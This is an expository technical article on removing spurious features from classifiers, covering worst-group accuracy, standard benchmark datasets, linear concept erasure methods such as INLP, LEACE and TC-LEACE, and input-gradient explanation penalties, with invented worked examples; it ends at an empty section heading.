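# Removing spurious features from classifiers with interpretability: explanation penalties, concept bottlenecks and feature ablation

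## What a spurious feature is and how its removal is measured

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to assign each input one label from a fixed set, such as a profession for a biography or a diagnosis for a photograph of skin. If the examples are biased, the classifier can come to rely on a spurious feature, or spurious cue, which is a property that predicts the label in training but not afterwards. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models compute their answers, have developed several ways to find such a feature inside a model and remove it, as an alternative to cleaning the data and training again.

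In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only professional biographies of male professors and female nurses. On this training set, a rule based on "he" and "she" can do as well as one based on words about research and patient care. A classifier that has learned the gender rule tends to label female professors as nurses and male nurses as professors, while remaining highly accurate on male professors and female nurses.

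A data fix changes the training examples, or how much each one counts, and then retrains the classifier. Here that would mean finding some female professors and male nurses. An internal fix uses a judgement about the model's explanations, concepts or features to change what the model computes or may rely on. For example, someone might notice that one part of the network responds to "she" and switch that part off. The practical question is when an internal fix works better than a data fix.

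### Spurious and core features

A core feature is a property of the input that the developers want the classifier to use. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but the developers do not want the classifier to use it. In the biographies, the description of the person's work is core and gender is spurious. If the classifier were instead predicting gender, pronouns would be core, so the distinction depends on the task as well as the text.

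*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a formal version. Split the input $x$ into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$, and let $y$ be the label. Then

$$p_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = p_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

Nurses' biographies mention patient care about as often in the training data as in the test data, but the share of women among the nurses is 100% in training and lower in the test data. The definition is exact, but it requires a test distribution, which a developer with only the training set does not have.

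Other definitions are causal. In *DDB* (2025), core features causally determine the correct label, while spurious features correlate with it because of peculiarities of the dataset. Its example is a set of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women with long hair, so gender and hair length both predict hair colour. But some non-causal correlations are stable and could be useful. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because both follow the moon. Enouen and Galhotra's *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (2025) likewise allows for an expert who keeps a nominally spurious concept because she expects it to stay reliable in practice.

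The strength of a correlation is also a poor guide to whether it is spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which proposes a taxonomy of the field, argues that strength should not be the criterion. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how strongly groups of features were associated with the labels in several datasets and found that a substantial fraction of the most strongly associated groups were mostly spurious. When all the professors in a dataset are male and all the nurses are female, gender predicts the label perfectly, so a search for weak or unreliable predictors would miss it. Marks and colleagues conclude that an unintended signal is a problem because it is unintended, however well it predicts. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as spurious, and the methods differ considerably in what that person has to examine.

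### Worst-group accuracy

Developers normally check a classifier on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training. They usually choose these examples at random from the available data, so thebiases in the training data also appear in the validation data. If the available data contain only male professors and female nurses, the validation data will too, and a classifier that predicts profession from gender alone will pass the check.

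The standard remedy comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cross every label with every value of the cue, which here gives four groups, and score each group separately. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these scores. The figures below are invented, for a classifier that leans heavily on gender:

| Accuracy | Men | Women |
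|---|---|---|
| Professors | 95% | 40% |
| Nurses | 30% | 95% |

If $a_g$ is the model's accuracy on group $g$, its worst-group accuracy is $\min_g a_g$, which here is 30%, the score for male nurses. Its average accuracy is $\sum_g p_g a_g$, where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the test data, so the average changes with the mix of groups. It is 95% if the test data contain only male professors and female nurses, 92% if female professors and male nurses each make up 2.5% of the data, and 65% if all four groups are the same size. The model is the same in all three cases, and its worst-group accuracy is 30% whenever all four groups are present.

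Marks and colleagues also measure reliance on the cue more directly, by comparing the profession classifier's answers with the gender labels, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". On four groups of equal size, the invented classifier would agree with the gender labels 80% of the time, while a classifier whose answers do not depend on gender would agree 50% of the time, whatever its accuracy on professions.

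### Ambiguous data, balanced data and the oracle

An ambiguous set is training data in which the cue and the label always agree, such as the male professors and female nurses, so nothing in the data distinguishes the two. In a balanced set, every combination of label and cue is equally common. Disambiguating data are labelled examples in which the cue and the label disagree, such as a female professor with the label "professor". Most datasets in this literature are skewed but not ambiguous, and a data fix can use the few disambiguating examples they contain.

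Marks and colleagues chose the ambiguous set as a worst case. They argue that such cases can arise in practice because the inputs for different classes sometimes come from different sources. If every scan of a sick patient came from one hospital and every scan of a healthy patient came from another, no training example would contradict a rule that classified patients by hospital.

To judge a repair, researchers also need to know how good the classifier could have been, so they train an oracle, a classifier of the same kind, on the balanced set. If the oracle and the repaired model both misclassify a tenth of the male nurses, gender is probably not the cause of the repaired model's errors.

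Anyone who can measure worst-group accuracy has at least some disambiguating data, and could train on it instead. Marks and colleagues had male nurses in their source data and deliberately left them out of training. This is a fair simulation of a developer who lacks such examples, and a handful may well be enough for a test but too few for training. Where such examples are plentiful, though, an internal fix has to work better than training on them.

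Disambiguating data can also be used during validation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows a common practice and chooses its training settings, and when to stop training, by the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. A method that trains without group labels may still depend on them for these choices.

### The datasets that recur

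For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The classifier has to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which names the occupation. Gender labels come from the pronouns.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, so only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

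*Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) reports that CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious cue. Their training set has 162,770 images, of which 1,387 show blond men.

The task in MetaShift is to classify images as cats or dogs, and the surroundings are the spurious cue. The name refers to more than one dataset. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) describes a method of building image sets from the Visual Genome collection, whereas Enouen and Galhotra use a version built from COCO, with 2,738 training images and indoor or outdoor scenes. Scores on the two are not directly comparable.

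The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) images show benign and malignant skin lesions. Enouen and Galhotra list seven artifacts as possible cues: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. These artifacts can be present or absent in 128 combinations, so Enouen and Galhotra report AUROC instead of worst-group accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random malignant image gets a higher score than a random benign one.

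A group's accuracy is less reliable when the group has few images. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they could balance the backgrounds in the validation and test sets. They stress that an ordinary validation set would share the training set's skew, and that tuning on it would probably be noisier. Their validation set is about a quarter the size of the training set, so with the same skew it would hold about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single image would change that group's accuracy by seven percentage points. Their average accuracy on Waterbirds weights the groups by their shares in the skewed training set, so it barely reflects accuracy on the rare groups.

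### Three procedures called retraining

After editing a model, one can continue training it on the same biased data. Enouen and Galhotra include this as a baseline, in which they delete the unwanted concepts and then fine-tune on the original examples. Marks and colleagues include a similar step as an optional last stage. If the edit disturbed the model's handling of the core feature, further training can partly restore it. But the cue still helps predict the labels in the biased data, so training may also bring back the model's reliance on it in any way the edit still allows.

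Retraining on reweighted or augmented data changes the balance between combinations of label and cue. Reweighting multiplies each example's training loss by a factor that is larger for rare combinations. To make the four groups in Waterbirds count equally, each waterbird on land would need about 21 times the average weight. Reweighting can't help an empty group, such as female professors in a dataset that has none, because there are no examples to weight. Augmentation adds altered examples, such as a waterbird on water with an image of bamboo mixed in. It can fill an empty group if someone already knows the cue and can create examples with the opposite one.

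The most expensive procedure is to collect new, balanced data and train on it, which experiments represent with the oracle. New collection, reweighting and augmentation are all data fixes, while further training on the same biased data after an edit is part of an internal fix. Some methods combine the two. In Enouen and Galhotra's CBDebug, a person marks concepts as spurious and the software converts those marks into weights for the training examples. A claim that a repair "beats retraining" is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure it was compared with.

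### Where a repair can act

A repair can change the data, the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), the hidden layers between input and output, or the final layer that turns the model's internal scores into a label. Each of these repairs requires a different human judgement.

| Place | Example of a repair | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reweighting or new examples | A group label for each example |
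| Loss | A penalty on explanations | An input mask marking the irrelevant parts |
| Hidden layers | Switching off internal features | A verdict on each feature |
| Final layer | Deleting concepts | A verdict on each concept |

The penalty in the second row is called explanation regularization. It adds a term to the loss that grows when the model's explanation points to masked parts of the input. One common explanation is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each part of the input. The features in the third row often come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations into many directions, few of them active at once. SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, zeroes the features that a person judges irrelevant to the task. Deleting concepts suits a concept bottleneck model, which first scores readable concepts such as "hooked beak"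 or "beach" and then predicts the label from those scores alone.

The rows are less tidy than they look. Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues propose, acts on the loss but needs group labels, since it minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $\ell$ the loss on one example and $P_g$ the distribution of group $g$. For convex losses, they prove under mild conditions that the solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed reweighting of the groups, so the method resembles a change to the training data.

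The number of judgements needed also differs. The number of masks or group labels grows with the number of training examples, of which CelebA has 162,770, while the number of verdicts grows with the number of concepts or features, which may be a few dozen or a few hundred. But a verdict works only if the person interprets the concept correctly and the concept encodes the cue and little else. Enouen and Galhotra warn that the concepts left after a deletion may still partly encode the deleted one.

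### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on another model's hidden activations without changing that model. For two classes, it computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Marks and colleagues use a probe as their profession classifier. They run each biography through Pythia-70M, a small language model, average the second-to-last layer's activations over all the words, and fit a logistic regression to the averages. When they retrain after an edit, they update only the probe.

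Probes can also test whether information about the cue remains after a repair. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar test on biographies. They deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Accuracy above 50% on new examples means that gender can still be predicted from the text. An occupation classifier may not use that information, however, because a model can carry information that never affects its answer. A nonlinear classifier might also be able to predict the cue when a linear probe cannot.

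## What theory says about removing a feature

A rule based on the cue and one based on the core feature can have the same training loss on an ambiguous set, such as the male professors and female nurses, and more examples of the same kind won't distinguish them. A learning algorithm may still arrive at one rule because of its architecture, its random starting point or a built-in preference for simpler rules, but the labels don't indicate which rule is right. Any deliberate repair therefore needs information from outside the labels.

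### What the labels leave open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many distinct models that perform equally well on held-out data, and warns that it will return an arbitrary one of them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that we cannot use performance on data like the training data to select a model for different data without further assumptions.

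The problem also arises outside ambiguous sets. *ZIN* (2022) constructs two processes that generate exactly the same data. In one, the shape of a handwritten digit is the stable predictor of the label and its colour is spurious, while in the other the roles are reversed. An algorithm that receives only inputs and labels must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong in one of them. Knowing which source each example came from can help identify the spurious feature, because a spurious correlation often varies between sources. But the sources have to differ enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives the condition for a Gaussian model that differences between sources expose every spurious direction, and finds that too little diversity makes recovery statistically impossible.

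A person's judgement that a feature encodes gender is outside information, and so is a single labelled biography of a female professor. The underdetermination argument therefore favours neither internal fixes nor data fixes. The judgement is enough only if the model stores the gender cue in a way that lets someone remove all of it without also removing the core feature.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its figures are arithmetic on normal distributions rather than experimental results. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The cue $a$ is also +1 or −1, and in training it always equals $y$. The model has two features, which are noisy readings of the label and the cue:

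$$c = y + \varepsilon_c,\quad \varepsilon_c \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,1^2), \qquad\qquad s = a + \varepsilon_s,\quad \varepsilon_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,0.5^2).$$

A reading with means ±1 and variance $\sigma^2$ contributes $2/\sigma^2$ times its value to the log-odds of the label, so the best classifier on the training data has the logit $2c + 8s$ and predicts +1 when this is positive. The cue gets four times the weight of the core feature because it is less noisy. The training data therefore favour the cue, which is worse than if they favoured neither feature.

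In a balanced set, $a$ is independent of $y$. When they agree, the logit has a mean of 10 in the right direction and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 + 16} \approx 4.5$, so the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. When they conflict, the mean is 6 in the wrong direction and accuracy falls to 9%. Setting $s$ to zero leaves $2c$, which is right 84.1% of the time in both cases. An oracle trained on balanced data would learn the same $2c$. This is the ideal case for an internal fix, because identifying and removing one spurious feature fully repairs the classifier without any examples in which $a$ and $y$ conflict.

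Real models rarely separate their features this neatly. Suppose the model's features are instead $s$ and $c' = c + 0.5s$, so some of the cue has leaked into the feature that looks like the core one. Before any repair, the logit is unchanged, because $2c' + 7s = 2c + 8s$. But zeroing the feature $s$ now leaves $2c' = 2c + s$, which still contains some of the cue.

| Classifier | Cue agrees with label | Cue conflicts with label |
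|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| $s$ zeroed, no leak | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $s$ zeroed, leak in $c'$ | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| The same, then retrained on balanced data | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| Leak in $c'$, $s$ kept, retrained on balanced data | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Retraining on the biased data raises the weight on $c'$ from 2 to about 2.8, but the threshold stays at zero and no answer changes. If several leaky features had survived, this retraining would favour those that carry more of the cue. The last two rows show that the effect of balanced data depends on whether $s$ is still there. If it is, balanced data repair the model completely, because the classifier can use the cue to subtract the leak by learning $2c' - s$, which equals $2c$. If $s$ has been zeroed, the classifier can't do this and balanced data don't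 help, so an ablation can destroy information that a later data fix would need.

Concept bottlenecks can leak in the same way. Sparse autoencoders can also leak through their reconstruction error, the part of a model's activations that their features fail to capture. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, this error accounts for 1–15% of the variance. Any part of the cue in this error remains after every gender feature is ablated.

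Ablation can also fail because of the value it puts in the feature's place. If the cue in the version without a leak is instead coded as $u = (s+1)/2$, then $u$ averages 1 for one value of the cue and 0 for the other, like a feature that is active on "she" and otherwise silent. The logit becomes $2c + 16u - 8$. Zero-ablation leaves $2c - 8$, which is positive only if $c$ exceeds 4, so the classifier answers −1 almost every time and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two labels) falls to about 50%. This happens because zero means "the other gender" for this feature, not "gender unknown". Mean-ablation sets $u$ to ½ instead, which gives $2c$ and 84.1% again.

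Further training on the biased data can correct this threshold shift, because the classifier only has to relearn its offset, but it can't fix the leak. If an edited model improves after such training, as the profession classifier did after SHIFT, its problem may have been a shifted threshold or a damaged core feature, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the cue is gone.

### Erasing a direction

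Someone who suspects a leak could use linear concept erasure, which deletes every direction in which the activations correlate with the cue, instead of deleting an interpretable feature. This requires examples labelled for the cue, but no one has to judge each feature.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the cue, such as gender, from the activations. It then projects the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions to which the classifier does not respond, so that the classifier can no longer predict gender. Other directions may still predict it, so INLP trains a new classifier on the projected activations and repeats the process until no linear classifier can beat guessing the majority gender. At that point the activations "linearly guard" gender. On a set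 of gendered word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%.

For a two-valued cue each round removes one dimension, and many of those removals are unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, obtained comparable guarding with a single projection, which deletes the difference between the two groups' means, and it disturbed the remaining word vectors less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then proved that group means are all that matters. For activations $X$ and a cue $Z$, these conditions are equivalent:

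$$X \text{ linearly guards } Z \iff \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \text{ for every } i \iff \operatorname{Cov}(X, Z) = 0.$$

Equal means are sufficient because of Jensen's inequality. For any linear predictor and any convex loss, the expected loss is at least what it would be if each example's features were replaced by its group's mean. If the groups share one mean, the predictor would then give the same output for every example, so no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

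Many projections satisfy the condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the activations least, on average, in squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W \,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between activations and cue. The formula rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, finds the part that covaries with the cue, undoes the rescaling on that part and subtracts it from the original activations. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the categories partly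 predictable. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the simpler method of deleting a steering direction (a single direction that represents a concept) is equivalent to LEACE if the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations. Otherwise, deleting the direction changes the activations more than necessary.

In the invented example, fitting LEACE on balanced data repairs even the leaky model, returning both groups to 84.1% without retraining. The cue moves $c'$ by 0.5 for every 1 it moves $s$, and LEACE deletes exactly that combination, leaving $c$.

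Fitting the eraser on the ambiguous set removes all linear information about profession along with gender. Because $Z = Y$ on every example, $\operatorname{Cov}(r(X), Z) = 0$ implies $\operatorname{Cov}(r(X), Y) = 0$, so no linear classifier can then beat a constant guess at either on that data. In the example, the only coordinate left is $c - s$, in which label and cue cancel. Fitting the eraser on other data avoids this problem. The fitting requires gender labels but no profession labels, so biographies from unrelated occupations might work, provided that gender in them is not correlated with descriptions of research or patient care.

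### Readers that are not linear

Even when the groups have equal means, a nonlinear classifier can use any other difference between them. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier to chance on the word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same vectors, and it predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. This may not matter much for a linear probe on the final activations, but it matters if the edit happens in an earlier layer, because the layers that follow are nonlinear.

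*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks. The method moves each vector to the network's decision boundary for gender, trains a new network and repeats. Erasure was still far from complete, since a nonlinear classifier of another type could predict gender from word vectors 69.9% of the time, compared with 94.4% after INLP. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activations, unless someone knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could encode the concept cryptographically.

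Even perfect erasure would have a price. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures it in bits. If the erased activations $X'$ contain no information about a concept $A$, then, under the assumptions of its proof,

$$I(X'; X) \le H(X \mid A),$$

so the information they retain about the original activations $X$ is at most the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $A$ is known. On an ambiguous set the label is a function of the cue, and a perfect eraser would leave no information about the label for any reader, linear or not. A stronger eraser only makes that failure more complete.

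With weaker correlations, the damage from erasing a feature grows gradually as the correlation strengthens. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports simulations in which the erased concept depends more and more on one useful coordinate. As the dependence increased, that coordinate became gradually harder to recover, while the independent coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable and predictions of the concept stayed at chance. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports a similar trade-off between erasing a concept and keeping useful information. It also finds that erasure does less damage to the representations of more capable models, which separate concepts better.

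### When the eraser takes the core feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that erasure can fail on data that are skewed but not ambiguous, even under conditions chosen to favour it. They assume that separate coordinates store the core feature and the cue, and that the cue's coordinates alone predict the cue perfectly. A linear classifier can then predict the cue without using the core feature.

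A classifier trained to predict the cue may also use the core feature. Standard training tends towards the classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. If the core feature predicts the cue on those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin. A gender classifier trained on skewed biographies therefore gives some weight to profession, and INLP deletes the resulting direction. Kumar and colleagues prove that this first step either mixes the two features or damages the core feature while leaving the cue intact, and that later steps cannot undo the damage. Each further step shrinks the activations, so after enough steps nothing may be left.

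Their experiments began with classifiers that did not use the cue, because it had the same value in every training example. Erasing the cue should not change such a classifier. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "never" as the cue. INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the data used for the erasure contained any correlation between cue and label. On two tasks with tweets, where the cues were the author's gender and race, accuracy ended below 60%.

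These results come from running INLP for far more steps than a sensible user would, with the task classifier frozen in the main experiments. But INLP could make a clean classifier depend on the cue even when stopped early. On a synthetic task in which cue and label agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at the seventh step, and by then changing the cue in the input shifted the predicted probability by about 25%. Adversarial training, in which the network learns the task while a second classifier tries to recover the cue, did little better. It reduced reliance on negation without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the tweets. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method built on a classifier for the cue will fail in similar ways, and they recommend testing any new erasure method on a clean classifier first.

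LEACE trains no such classifier, so the proof does not cover it. It does have a similar weakness, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make explicit by splitting the covariance that LEACE deletes:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, Z) = (1-q)\,k_0 + q\,k_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

In the biographies, the covariance between activations and gender is $(1-q)k_0 + qk_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, where $q$ is the share of nurses, $k_0$ and $k_1$ are the covariances among professors and among nurses, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the shares of women in the two professions, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their mean activations. The first two terms describe how activations vary with gender within a profession, which is what a repair should remove. The last term points from the professors' mean activation to the nurses', and it grows as the gender shares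 move apart. LEACE removes the sum of all three terms.

In the invented example, if the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, the same skew as in Waterbirds, fitting LEACE on that data leaves the coordinate $c - 0.9s$. A classifier refitted on this coordinate is right about 96% of the time when cue and label conflict but only 54% when they agree. LEACE has overcorrected, so the classifier now does worst on the common groups.

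### Erasure within each class

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to protect the core feature directly. Their projection, SPLICE, removes the covariance with the cue, as LEACE does, but leaves the covariance with the label unchanged. On *Bias in Bios*, they varied the correlation between being a professor and being male, erased gender and refitted the last layer. SPLICE kept higher worst-group accuracy than LEACE as the correlation grew.

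However, Holstege and colleagues also prove that refitting a linear classifier without regularization gives identical predictions for every projection that deletes the same directions. SPLICE can therefore help when the classifier stays frozen or when regularization limits the refit, but it preserves no more linear information about the label than the other projections do. In the invented example, an unregularized refit would give the same 54% and 96%. SPLICE has no solution on an ambiguous set, because it would have to delete and preserve the same direction.

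He et al. argue that guarding a cue across the whole population is the wrong goal. If the label and cue are associated, activations that predict the label linearly cannot guard the cue both across the population and within each class. Suppose a classifier separates nurses from another profession, the cue is gender, and a larger share of the women than of the men are nurses. Population-wide guarding requires men and women to have the same average score for "nurse", but an accurate classifier will give women a higher average even if it ignores gender. A classifier that separates the two professions equally well for both sexes can equalize the averages only by scoring women lower than men in the same profession.

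Using *Bias in Bios*, Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between men and women of the same profession in the share classified correctly. Erasing gender with LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. This may be because population-wide guarding permits gender signals within a profession, which a refitted classifier can use.

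He and colleagues propose an alternative, TC-LEACE, which deletes only the within-class terms $k_0$ and $k_1$. In the skewed example, this removes only $s$, which restores 84.1% in both groups and would also remove the leak in $c'$. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar with INLP in their fair classification experiments, where they fitted each gender classifier on the members of a single, randomly chosen profession. He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and a chest tube, a common treatment for it, as the cue. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and the tube was not much easier to detect within each diagnosis than after LEACE. Because they were concerned with privacy, they measured whether the tube could be inferred from the activations and did not report worst-group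 accuracy.

Within-class erasure needs labelled examples from the rare groups, so it competes directly with fixing the data. Of the 1,423 X-rays with a chest tube, only 170 show no collapsed lung, and these are the only examples of how a tube appears in the activations when the patient has no collapsed lung. He et al. require at least 50 examples of every combination of label and cue in the data used to fit the eraser. On an ambiguous set, both within-class terms are zero, so TC-LEACE would change nothing, whereas LEACE would delete the label.

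## Planted shortcuts and penalties on input gradients

Explanation regularization changes how a model is trained, unlike erasure, which edits the model after training. A person marks the irrelevant parts of the input in a mask. Because the mask provides information that the labels don't, the method can in principle work even on an ambiguous dataset.

Researchers often test such penalties on a planted shortcut, a cue they add to the data themselves. Because they know exactly which part of the input is spurious, they can produce the mask with a few lines of code. They can also randomize the cue in the test set, so that a rule based on it fails there, and train the same network on data without the cue to see how well a fully repaired network would perform. With natural data, all of this takes extra labelling or collection, and people may still disagree about which features are spurious.

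### The loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the penalty on which much of the later work builds. Their loss has three terms:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

Here $n$ indexes the examples, $k$ the classes and $d$ the parts of the input, such as pixels. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the predicted probabilities $\hat y$ match the labels $y$. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the parameters $\theta$ small.

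The middle term is the penalty on explanations. The mask $A$ is 1 for irrelevant parts of the input and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities, summed over the classes, would change if a part of the input changed slightly. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally, and $\lambda_1$ sets the weight of the term. Each example has its own row in the mask, so the mask can mark a cue whose position varies between images. An unannotated example gets a row of zeros and adds nothing to the penalty.

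Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the relevant parts because even relevant inputs should have small gradients when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They also preferred a soft penalty to deleting the marked parts altogether, because human annotations may be imprecise.

### Why the penalty uses log probabilities

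A logistic classifier with two classes shows what the sum of log probabilities does. Let $p = \sigma(w x_s + \dots)$ be the predicted probability of the first class, where $x_s$ is the cue and $w$ its weight. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $x_s$ is $(1-p)w$, and that of $\log(1-p)$ is $-pw$. They add up to $(1-2p)w$, so the penalty on this example is

$$\lambda_1 (1-2p)^2 w^2 .$$

For a confident classifier, the factor $(1-2p)^2$ is close to 1, so the penalty is almost the same as weight decay applied to the cue alone. Penalizing the gradient of the probability itself, $p(1-p)w$, would give $\lambda_1 p^2(1-p)^2w^2$. At $p = 0.99$, the factor multiplying $\lambda_1 w^2$ is 0.96 with log probabilities and about 0.0001 with the probability. A planted cue makes a classifier very confident on its training data, so the penalty on the probability's gradient would nearly vanish where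 the classifier relies on the cue most. The classifier could even reduce this penalty by giving the cue more weight. Ross and colleagues report that log probabilities performed best in practice.

The log version has a different gap, because its penalty is zero when $p = 0.5$, whatever the weight. A classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half on every example therefore incurs no penalty.

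Penalizing an input gradient also has an advantage over zeroing a hidden feature, because the gradient adds up every path from the input to the output. In the previous section's invented example, a hidden feature $c' = c + 0.5s$ contained some of the cue, and zeroing the feature $s$ left that part in place. Suppose the inputs are $c$ and $s$ and the network's logit is $a c' + v s$. Its derivative with respect to the input $s$ is $0.5a + v$, so a strong penalty pushes $v$ towards $-0.5a$. With $a = 2$, the network then learns $2c' - s = 2c$, which no longer depends on the cue, even though it trained only on biased data. This works only if the cue mixes into $c'$ inside the network. If an unmasked pixel also carries the cue, the penalty doesn't apply to that pixel.

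### Three planted datasets

Ross and colleagues trained a small network, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, on several datasets with two competing rules. The best known is Decoy MNIST, which adds a decoy to the images in MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The decoy is a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner. In the training set the square's shade is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so the shade alone identifies the digit. In the test set the shade is random.

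On ordinary MNIST, the network was 98% accurate in training and 96% on the test set. With the decoy, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. Since guessing would give 10%, the network must have learned something about the digits' shapes as well. When the mask covered the square in every training image, test accuracy returned to 96%, even though the shade still matched the digit in all of those images.

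Each of the 100 rows in the Iris-Cancer table combines four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements of a breast tumour. Both sets of measurements predict the label, and Ross and colleagues treated the flower measurements as the shortcut. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, but it fell to 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test set. After training with a penalty on the input gradients for those columns, test accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

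Toy Color contains 5 × 5 coloured images in two classes, which can be told apart by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels have the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule on every restart. Penalizing its input gradients at the corners made it learn the other rule instead, but this required annotations on about a thousand images, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch included annotated images, 50 were enough. Batches contained 256 images, so if 50 annotated images were scattered at random, a typical batch would contain one or none, and many updates would not include the penalty.

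The network switched rules gradually, using a mixture of both over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of annotations. Penalizing the corners, which blocked the easier rule, also meant that the network needed more training images to become accurate than it did without a penalty. A mask that instead penalized everything except the corners cut the number of images needed for 95% accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100. A mask therefore reduces the number of training images needed when it steers the network toward a rule that is easy to learn, and may increase it when it blocks such a rule.

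### Choosing the strength of the penalty

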